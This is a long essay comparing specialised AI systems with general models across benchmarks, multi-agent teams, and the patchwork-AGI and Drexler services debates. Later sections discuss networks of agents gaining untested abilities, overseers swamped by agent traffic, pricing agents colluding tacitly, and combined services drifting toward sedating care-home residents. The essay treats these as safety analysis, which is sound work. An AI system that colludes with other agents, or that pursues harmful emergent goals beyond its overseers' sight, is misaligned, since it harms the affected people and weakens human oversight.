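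Logic and puzzles gained little from training in other fields, and Yang and colleagues think this is because they are rarer in pretraining text. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that mathematics, coding and science transfer well because pretraining covers them heavily, and that reinforcement learning mainly draws out and refines what the model already knows.

Other experiments fit this pattern. *PILOT* (2026) reports that training on mathematics improved coding, and that training on coding improved mathematics slightly less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that models trained only on mathematics lost less with reinforcement learning than with imitation, but made limited gains outside mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements improved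 on standard mathematics tests with reinforcement learning but not with imitation, though this is transfer within mathematics.

A newer study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, makes reinforcement learning look less dependable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but not with everything else. Training the models to imitate worked solutions made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved at some. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited the smaller Qwen better.

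Cheng and colleagues explain these differences by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out:

P(strategy, answer | question) = P(strategy | question) × P(answer | question, strategy)

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning affects other fields mainly through the first factor, by making strategies that worked in training more likely. This helps with a new task if the same strategies work there, but hurts if the task needs a strategy that training has made rare. On one coding question, for example, the original Qwen model compared every pair of items in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics, it used a faster search method in 11 of 16.

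Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new to the model, but 16 attempts could easily miss one that the original model used once in a hundred attempts.

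All of these models had learned from a huge range of text before training on a single field, and much of the transfer seems to have depended on this. A program for analysing fly genes and a care robot's controller, built separately, would have no such shared knowledge. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for specialising a general model than for trying to make specialised systems general.

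The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38 to 25 per cent. When they trained it on mathematics first, it reached 41 per cent in science and kept its gains in mathematics. After training on science, mathematics and logic in turn, the model scored 27 per cent in science and 64 per cent in logic, compared with 40 and 95 per cent after training on all three together. A company that adds applications as customers arrive would tend to train its system in sequence. To train on everything together, it would have to keep the data from all its earlier customers, which some of them, such as hospitals, might not allow.

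## Do general models make specialised systems unnecessary?

A company that can't keep its customers' data could avoid the problem by not building separate applications at all. It could wait for a general model that does the same jobs. The best-known argument for waiting is the bitter lesson. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over the history of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought the difference was large, and he based his conclusion on four observations:

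1. Researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps at first, and the researchers enjoy it.
3. Progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computing into search and learning.

He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. If computers never improved, researchers could make progress only by adding knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Chess researchers had spent years encoding what good players know when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In the 1970s, statistical methods had already beaten speech recognisers that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

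Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, could only play chess, yet he counts it as a success for general methods. His essay is therefore a strong argument against handwritten rules like those in MYCIN and Cyc, but a much weaker one against a specialised neural network that learns from a lot of data.

### Two replies to the bitter lesson

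In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Sutton's examples all come from closed domains, such as games, speech recognition and object classification. Common sense is open-ended, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter when understanding a news story or improvising an air filter, as the Apollo 13 engineers had to.

Marcus supported this with errors by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them, it placed the clothes at "my mom's house". It also gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six leave and three more join. He thought more data and computing would not make such systems reliable without explicit knowledge and internal models of the world.

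Current language models answer these questions easily, and they were built mostly with the approach Marcus doubted. But his distinction between closed and open domains is still useful. Homes are very open domains, and general robot controllers fail at simple household tasks when there is clutter around the target.

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel accepted a weak form of the lesson, that AI needs a large amount of computing to approach human abilities. He thinks most people in the field already knew this. He rejected the strong form, that scale is all you need, because running a stupid method on more machines doesn't make it clever.

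As evidence, he cited a leak showing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, surrounds its language model with about 600,000 lines of conventional software. He also pointed out that Sutton's own project, which applies reinforcement learning on a larger scale, still suffers from catastrophic forgetting.

The strong form goes further than Sutton's essay, which leaves room for inventing better methods as long as they improve with more computing. The two men disagree about whether the handwritten parts will last. Claude Code's extra software doesn't settle this, because Sutton also expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term. A better test is whether developers can remove such software as the models improve, and OpenAI has reported one case where they could.

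### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students, who have ten hours to solve six hard programming problems. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describes o1-ioi, a specialised version of its general model o1 that entered in 2024. It worked as follows:

1. OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems.
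2. For each part of a contest problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs.
3. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs.
4. The software ranked the groups, with penalties for programs that failed tests.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-built selection added nearly 60 points.

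OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without dividing them into parts or designing an elaborate selection method. The model made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. o3 scored about 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had learned to check its fast programs by comparing their answers with those of a slow but simple program. This replaced much of the checking that people had designed for o1-ioi.

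Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much each stage contributed:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| Full o1-ioi system | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The specialised work raised o1's rating by 541 points in total, and o3 scored another 510 points higher without most of that work. But OpenAI used much more computing power to train o3, and it did not report what o3 would have scored with the hand-built strategy. The comparison shows that a better general model can beat a specialised version of an older one, but specialising o3 might still have helped.

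Specialised strategies have come back. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. It was the first such model to reach the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete training process for these contests, followed by rounds of correction while the model works on a problem. Specialising a weaker model is still worthwhile for a team that can't afford the strongest general one.

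### Mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a geometrical deduction program. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

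A year later, two general models, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI, each solved five problems and scored 35. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The problems change every year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the general models needed less help.

Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based system, solved five of the 2025 problems too, and its proofs were formally verified. General models have since become able to formalise and verify proofs as well. GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof that another OpenAI model had produced.

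### Medicine

Google made Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by fine-tuning a general model on medical questions. Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues beat it with GPT-4, without training it on medicine (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). For each new question, their method, Medprompt, finds similar exam questions and shows them to GPT-4 with their answers and reasoning that GPT-4 itself generated. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times with the options in a different order, and Medprompt picks the most common answer.

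GPT-4 scored above 90 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, using a prompting method called Medprompt. It made 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialised model, Med-PaLM 2. It also needed about a tenth as many runs per question as Med-PaLM 2, which used up to 44. However, GPT-4 was probably a stronger model to begin with, and Medprompt used medical data in the form of worked examples. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

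Exams of this kind no longer separate the best models, and the debate is now about products that doctors use at work. One is OpenEvidence, a language model specialised in medical literature. The company estimates that 40 per cent of American physicians use it. Two studies from June 2026 compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on the study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital group NYU Langone. The other study is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

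| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from an organisation's version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who judged the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

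In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of system that won. This may not be a coincidence, since doctors probably ask specialised and general systems for different things. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who was not involved in Oermann's study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

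Both studies also have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence says Oermann's group had asked for access to its system in order to build a competing product. Oermann says the group disclosed its relevant interests. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey for the study by Feng and colleagues. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about 1 per cent of them completed the survey.

The best evidence for OpenEvidence comes from a further check with questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on its own users' questions and by 14 points on the HealthBench questions. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to the choice of questions, although the same small group of volunteers judged both sets.

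A larger test from November 2026 produced mixed results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems 1,536 tasks based on Chinese-language materials. Two medical systems scored highest overall, Baichuan-M4 with 0.563 out of 1 and OpenEvidence with 0.449, but the general model Kimi-K3 was almost level with OpenEvidence at 0.446.

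All ten systems answered at least 97 per cent of the questions about medical guidelines correctly. In the hardest tasks, they received a patient's laboratory report without a statement of the problem, and none scored above 0.45. OpenEvidence came first on these reports but only seventh on tasks that stated the question and supplied the necessary facts. The scoring also gave points for naming a source, which suits OpenEvidence because it is designed to cite the literature. Zhao and colleagues warn that two medical systems are too few to draw conclusions about the whole class.

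Other medical models have done worse. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 language models and found that general ones consistently did better, with GPT-5.2 scoring 39.2 per cent. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did not beat several of the general ones, but notes that the systems also differed in size and age. Nearly all such comparisons have this problem. A fair test of specialisation would compare a model with a medically trained copy of itself, and few of these studies did so.

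### Finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent and BloombergGPT about 43.

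BloombergGPT kept a small lead over the general model at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents. An older and far simpler kind of program, trained for this one job, beat both. The result is old, but a bank that only needs to extract names from millions of documents could still reasonably prefer the simple program.

### Where specialists still lead

AlphaFold remains the clearest example of a specialised system that general models have not replaced. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein is folded. The network combines many such clues with what it learned from structures measured in laboratories, then outputs a position for each atom.

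AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Adding this ability required a redesigned network and new training data, as Goertzel said any extension of AlphaFold would. The redesign also removed some of the geometrical knowledge built into the previous version, so Sutton's lesson applied even to this specialised system. Claude, a general model, relied on existing folding programs to design its protein binders.

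Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a more recent case. It learned from decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, and it generates many possible paths for each storm. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

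The hurricane model benefited from training on ordinary weather as well as cyclones. But none of that broader training came from language, and training on text about hurricanes would hardly help a model calculate where one will be on a given day.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a model trained to make predictions from hospital records, such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or whether an insurer would refuse to pay. The version with a billion adjustable weights beat general models up to 70 times its size, even after the researchers had fine-tuned those models on the same tasks. It scored 3.6 to 6.8 per cent higher on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk.

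Oermann also worked on this study, so the same hospital group found general models better at answering doctors' questions and a small specialist model better at predicting what would happen to patients. Even the specialist, Lang1, was trained mostly on general text. Only about 11 per cent of its pretraining text came from hospital records, and the rest came from the internet.

Self-driving cars mix the two approaches. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2022, Goertzel said he suspected that narrow AI would be enough to drive as well as an average person, although it kept failing in odd situations at left turns. Waymo has since run driverless taxis in several American cities. In late 2025 the company said that one part of its system, trained with the help of Gemini, used general knowledge of the world to interpret rare scenes. This is close to the arrangement Goertzel proposes.

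### What separates the two groups?

Two possible explanations are the form of the data and whether a system can get exact feedback on its answers.

| Field | Form of the data | Exact feedback? | Current leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Text and code | Yes, within seconds | General models |
| Olympiad mathematics | Text | Yes, if the proof is formal | General models, with some specialists close |
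| Doctors' questions | Text | No | Unclear |
| Hospital predictions | Private records | Yes, after weeks or months | Small specialists |
| Protein structure | Sequences and atomic positions | Yes, but experiments are slow | Specialists |
| Hurricane paths | Grids of weather measurements | Yes, within days | Specialists |

In these cases, general models do best when the work consists of text like their training data, and specialised systems lead when it doesn't. Hospital notes are text, but they are private and full of abbreviations, so a model trained on the web has seen little like them. The specialists' advantage could shrink, because developers can train general models on other kinds of data, as robot builders already do with arm movements.

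Exact feedback helps specialised systems as much as general models, so it doesn't fully explain which performs better. It allowed o3 to practise programming on a huge scale. But chess has perfect feedback too, and when o3 won a tournament for general models in August 2025, it played far worse than an ordinary chess program. Feedback does affect how confidently we can tell which system is better. Forecasters know within a week which model was right about a hurricane, while the two studies of OpenEvidence had to rely on doctors' opinions.

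Small specialised models remain useful even in fields where general models are better, because they cost less per answer. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and the most expensive model in its comparison. If the expensive model cost five cents per answer, a hospital that wanted a million predictions a year would pay 50,000 dollars for it and 100 dollars for the small one. In *LiveMedBench*, a larger MedGemma also roughly matched the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both scored only about 6 per cent, and a hospital would want to know that the answers were good before it considered the price.

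Five cents is negligible for a single difficult diagnosis, so the hospital should use whichever model is most accurate. Cost therefore matters mainly for large volumes of fairly simple work. Falling prices for general models will reduce the cost advantage of small specialised models, but specialised models are getting cheaper too.

The need for guarantees is a stronger reason to keep conventional programs than to keep specialised neural networks. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, but it can still be wrong, and so can the hurricane model. A database query or a Lean checker follows fixed rules that people can inspect. General models increase the demand for such programs because they produce so much output that needs checking. A general model may find a proof that no specialised system could, but a mathematician can trust the proof because a small program has checked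 it.

Of the four factors, the form of the data therefore best explains which specialised neural networks are still in use. Cost and guarantees explain why companies still use other narrow programs, usually with a general model controlling when they run.

### Is a general model partly a collection of specialists?

The general models that won these contests were trained extensively in the relevant fields. OpenAI gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than o1. For the 2025 olympiad, Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints on approaching the questions. DeepSeek trained one of its general models on the output of six specialist models. A defender of specialised systems could argue that such a model is partly a collection of specialists in one network, and that its victories show how well specialisation works.

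Some of the medical results fit this description. Models that can recite almost every guideline but cannot apply them to a laboratory report seem to have been trained to pass exams. Zhao and colleagues caution that the two kinds of task also differed in format and scoring, so the gap may have other causes.

If general models were only collections of specialised skills, training in one field should do little for the others. Researchers could test this by training one of two copies of a pretrained model in ten fields, then training both in an eleventh that neither had practised. If the copy trained in ten fields needed far fewer examples to become good at the eleventh, its earlier training must have taught it something general. If it needed just as many as the other copy, the view that general models are only collections would be largely right.

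Another test is to leave one field out of a large model's training and measure what else gets worse. Black and colleagues did this with the robot model π0.5 and found that recordings of different robots doing other jobs helped it with housework. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, training Lang1 on several hospital tasks together improved its performance on others. These fields are closely related, however, and it would be more surprising if removing mathematics from a model's training made it worse at comforting a frightened patient.

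Researchers could also find the parts of the network that are most active during mathematics, switch them off and see whether the model can still write a program or diagnose an illness. Some shared parts would be unsurprising because every field uses language, so evidence for general ability would have to come from shared parts that do something more demanding, such as detecting that a plan has failed.

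GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 counts against the simplest version of the reply, because a collection of specialists should struggle where none of them has experience. But OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar puzzles. AI companies seldom publish how much of a model's training went to each field, so outsiders cannot tell how unfamiliar those environments were to the model.

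## Could many specialised systems together amount to general intelligence?

If a general model is partly a collection of specialists in one network, a group of separate specialists might also be generally intelligent, even if none of its members is. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed something like this for the human mind in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a huge number of small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself.

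One of Minsky's examples was a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin chooses a spot, Add puts another block on top, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on still simpler agents for seeing and moving. Together they enable the child to build a tower, even though no single agent understands what a tower is.

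If Minsky was right that the human mind is made of narrow agents, general intelligence can come from narrow parts. But his agents would be useless outside the mind they belong to, so his theory doesn't show that separately built products would combine into general intelligence.

### SingularityNET

Goertzel and his colleagues launched SingularityNET in 2017 as a market where programs could buy services from one another. A developer publishes a program with a price, and other programs can call it and pay in a digital currency. For example, a program that summarises medical records could pay an image-analysis program to interpret a scan it can't read, then add the result to its summary. Goertzel hoped that enough exchanges like this would make the network more intelligent than any program in it.

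For specialised systems to amount to general intelligence together, programs would have to recognise what they can't do, find a suitable service, describe the task to it and judge the answer. At present people do most of this. According to AI Agent Store (2026), a directory of AI products, developers or users choose the services and their order, manage the payments and review the results. Another directory entry, Alchemy's *SingularityNET*, describes a working marketplace and several unfinished products, including a blockchain and a tool for launching agents.

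Directory entries are weak evidence, but SingularityNET does not seem to have published a case in which its programs organised themselves to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. The sector is also small. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* puts the total value of tokens for AI and decentralised computing at about 1 to 2 per cent of the cryptocurrency market.

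### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out a much more detailed version of the idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people who imagine advanced AI are too quick to picture a single mind. Companies mostly sell AI as services, such as translation or image recognition, and he expected these services to multiply until they covered every task. His argument has three steps:

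1. Advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks.
2. The work of developing AI consists of human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate the development of AI.

The generality comes from the third step. Suppose a care home needs a system to detect a new infection, and no existing service can do it. Development services could interpret the request, suggest a design, build the system, test it and monitor it in use. Together the services could handle tasks that nobody had prepared for, although each system they built would still do only its own job.

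Drexler thought this would be safer than building one AGI. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, but each job ends when the translation is finished, so the work doesn't require long-term planning. Developers can also test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. And if services already did everything useful, companies would gain little from building an agent that rewrites itself. He still saw many risks, since the same services could help criminals, make products more addictive or build a dangerous agent for anyone who asked.

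Drexler is right only if most valuable work divides into bounded tasks and the development services can build new services fast enough. If no service for treating cholera exists, for example, a cholera patient can't wait for one to be built.

He also said little about general models, which now give new AI services much of their breadth. But he allowed for services with very broad knowledge, so the use of general models doesn't refute his claims about safety.

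### Patchwork AGI

Drexler described something that developers might build deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more worried that it could happen without anyone intending it. They call the result a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that is generally intelligent even though each agent falls short of AGI.

One proposed example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the work and assigns it to the others. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. On this view, if agents cooperated this way across enough kinds of work, borrowing or buying whatever skills they lacked, the network could do nearly everything a person can.

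For many specialised systems to amount to general intelligence together, they need complementary skills, a way to find and understand one another, and low connection costs. Common standards for communication between agents already exist. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to remain varied because businesses won't pay for the strongest model when a cheap specialist is good enough. They think general intelligence could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks.

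Part of their case has since weakened, because single models can now do more and so leave fewer gaps for other agents to fill. They wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that took a person more than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more.

The hypothesis matters for safety because developers usually test models one at a time, so a network could have abilities that nobody had measured even if every member passed its tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields. They also propose confining agents to controlled markets, with guarded connections to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, and automatic halts if activity rises too fast.

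They argue that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can regulate the transactions between agents more easily than the calculations inside a model. This seems right for a small network whose messages people can read. They acknowledge that in a large network, the volume of messages could overwhelm the people checking them.

### Who does the coordinating?

A group of specialised systems needs something to divide up the problem, assign each part to a system and detect wrong answers. If that job takes general intelligence, the group is only as general as its coordinator, which uses the specialised systems as tools.

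Some evidence suggests that the coordinator doesn't have to be the most capable member. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a small language model, with 8 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning to direct other models and tools. It scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 35.1 per cent for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. However, the coordinator was itself a general model.

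*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups working on 30 mathematical tasks. Specialists could interpret the actions of only a few other members, while generalists could interpret many. Groups of generalists did better when members had to coordinate their decisions. When members had competing objectives, groups did better with mostly specialists and a few generalists to mediate between them. The results suggest that a group needs some generalists, but they may not carry over to language models because the agents were simple search programs.

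People can coordinate specialised systems in advance by writing a fixed procedure, but each procedure works for one kind of task, so someone has to write another for the next kind.

### Teams of copies

Most current agent teams, such as the 950 Claude agents that searched for CRISPR-like enzymes, consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. Experiments with such teams can show whether dividing up the work helps, but they provide little evidence about whether specialised systems together amount to general intelligence, because every copy starts with the same broad knowledge.

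Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they debated, and in others a coordinator directed them. The researchers gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
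|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The table makes teams look better than they were overall, because it shows only the best of four team designs for each task. Averaged over all designs and tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, with a relative change of −0.3 per cent.

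Financial analysis suited teams because its parts are fairly independent. One agent could read about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. But a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for making the wall. For the same performance, teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that models process and companies usually charge for.

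Kim and colleagues also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. Yang and Shi tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), using about 7,950 customer service conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team of agents had one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy.

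In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. It was 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two cases, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

But this team had a serious design fault. The agent that planned the work never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three-quarters of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. A better team might have lost by much less, although the fault is a realistic example of what can go wrong when a company divides a job among agents.

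*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that automatically design teams of AI agents. The teams generally did worse than a much simpler method, which has one model answer five times and takes the most common answer. They also cost up to ten times as much. The teams clearly helped only on very hard mathematics problems, and only with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

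The researchers then designed a team by hand for a problem about investors' profits. One agent worked out the structure of the question, others found the prices, and others did the calculations. Ordinary code passed the work between them and compared the results. This team did better than the automatic ones and, with most models, better than the five-answer vote. The researchers had planned its coordination themselves, knowing in advance what the problems would look like.

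### Teams of different models

Teams of different models are a closer test of the proposal. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and assigned roles did better than sixteen identical agents. A mixture of three models also beat the average of the three working alone. That result doesn't show whether the mixture beat the best of the three, which is the comparison a company would need when choosing between a team and a single agent.

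*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of models with single models, using 23 models and difficult science questions. A larger group would do much better than any one model if something could always pick out the right answer. In practice, adding models nearly always lowered the score, whether a router chose the model, the models voted or another model judged their answers. The group usually did worse than its best member. Groups from the same family of models did best, but even they seldom improved much on a single model.

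The study also included models that other developers had specialised in physics and chemistry. Two of these shared a base with Llama 3.1, an ordinary general model, which beat them even in their own fields. The specialised models were small, and fine-tuning on chemistry text is very different from building something like AlphaFold. But the result means that a team of models described as specialists can lack any expertise to share.

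Even a team that has an expert may fail to use that expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also gave the teams some protection against a member that was trying to mislead them.

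Discussion can also remove the differences that made the team useful. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), different models were best at different tasks, but they became much more alike after one round of seeing each other's full solutions. Debate between different models helped with a packing problem where mistakes were easy to locate, but it did worse than debate between copies of one model on a mathematical problem where mistakes were hard to locate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of ten small agents did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one set of arithmetic problems, a mixed team scored 33.7 per cent, while a single-model team scored 58.8 per cent.

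The most successful mixed team so far may be Fugu Ultra, a product from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The company's *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model that either answers a request itself or assembles a team of other companies' models, then checks and combines their work. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) compares Fugu Ultra's scores on 11 benchmarks with those of three models it uses, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three on seven benchmarks, tied on one and did slightly worse on three. On a software repair test, it scored 73.7 per cent, compared with 69.2 per cent for the best single model.

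Early users were less impressed. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found it "incredibly slow", with his usual coding tests taking 30 minutes. Another user had it build a small game, which took 22 minutes and cost $7.32. Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred its game. Sakana AI has since updated the system with newer models, and its *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points. All the models in The Decoder's comparison are general ones, though, so Fugu Ultra combines general models with somewhat different strengths.

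None of these experiments combined systems as different as a gene-analysis program and a care robot. Also, when Kim and colleagues compare teams with single agents, they count a model that uses tools as a single agent, so Claude running protein-folding programs would not be a team in their study. The poor results of many teams are therefore evidence against dividing the reasoning among several language models, but not against giving one general model good specialised programs.

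### Goals that no member has

A group of systems can also behave badly when each one works as intended. Suppose a care home uses three services, one to reduce falls, one to help residents sleep, and one to keep the night shift quiet. Together they could drift towards keeping residents sedated in bed, which would improve all three measures, although nobody chose that as a goal.

Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs in simulated markets learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. They also warn that it may be hard to say who is responsible when many agents contribute to a harmful result.

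This is a problem for Drexler's claim that bounded services are safer. He acknowledges it, writing that connected services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors" and that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. His safety argument works best for services like translation, where a person uses the result and the job ends, and is weaker when each service's output triggers the next in a cycle that never stops.

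### Tools instead of AGI

Some people want specialised systems because they hope never to build AGI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the main danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable, but it is narrow and runs only when someone gives it a protein. Aguirre argues that tools like this could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, while people stay in control. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used for the largest systems, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties.

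Goertzel could therefore support a biomedical program as a step towards AGI, while Aguirre could support the same program because, in his view, it makes AGI less necessary.

The usual reply is that tools won't stay separate. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools commercially, because a tool has to wait for a person to decide what to do with each result. A hospital with separate programs for diagnosis, prescriptions and appointments pays staff to carry information between them. An agent that connected the programs would save much of that work, and nearby hospitals would then be under pressure to install one too. Each step would be small, but the result could have all three of the properties that worry Aguirre.

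The experiments with agent teams complicate this reply, because joining systems often makes them slower, more expensive and less accurate. Companies may have less commercial reason to build a network of many agents than to build one general agent that uses many tools. That would not help Aguirre much, because a single general agent is even closer to what he wants to prevent.

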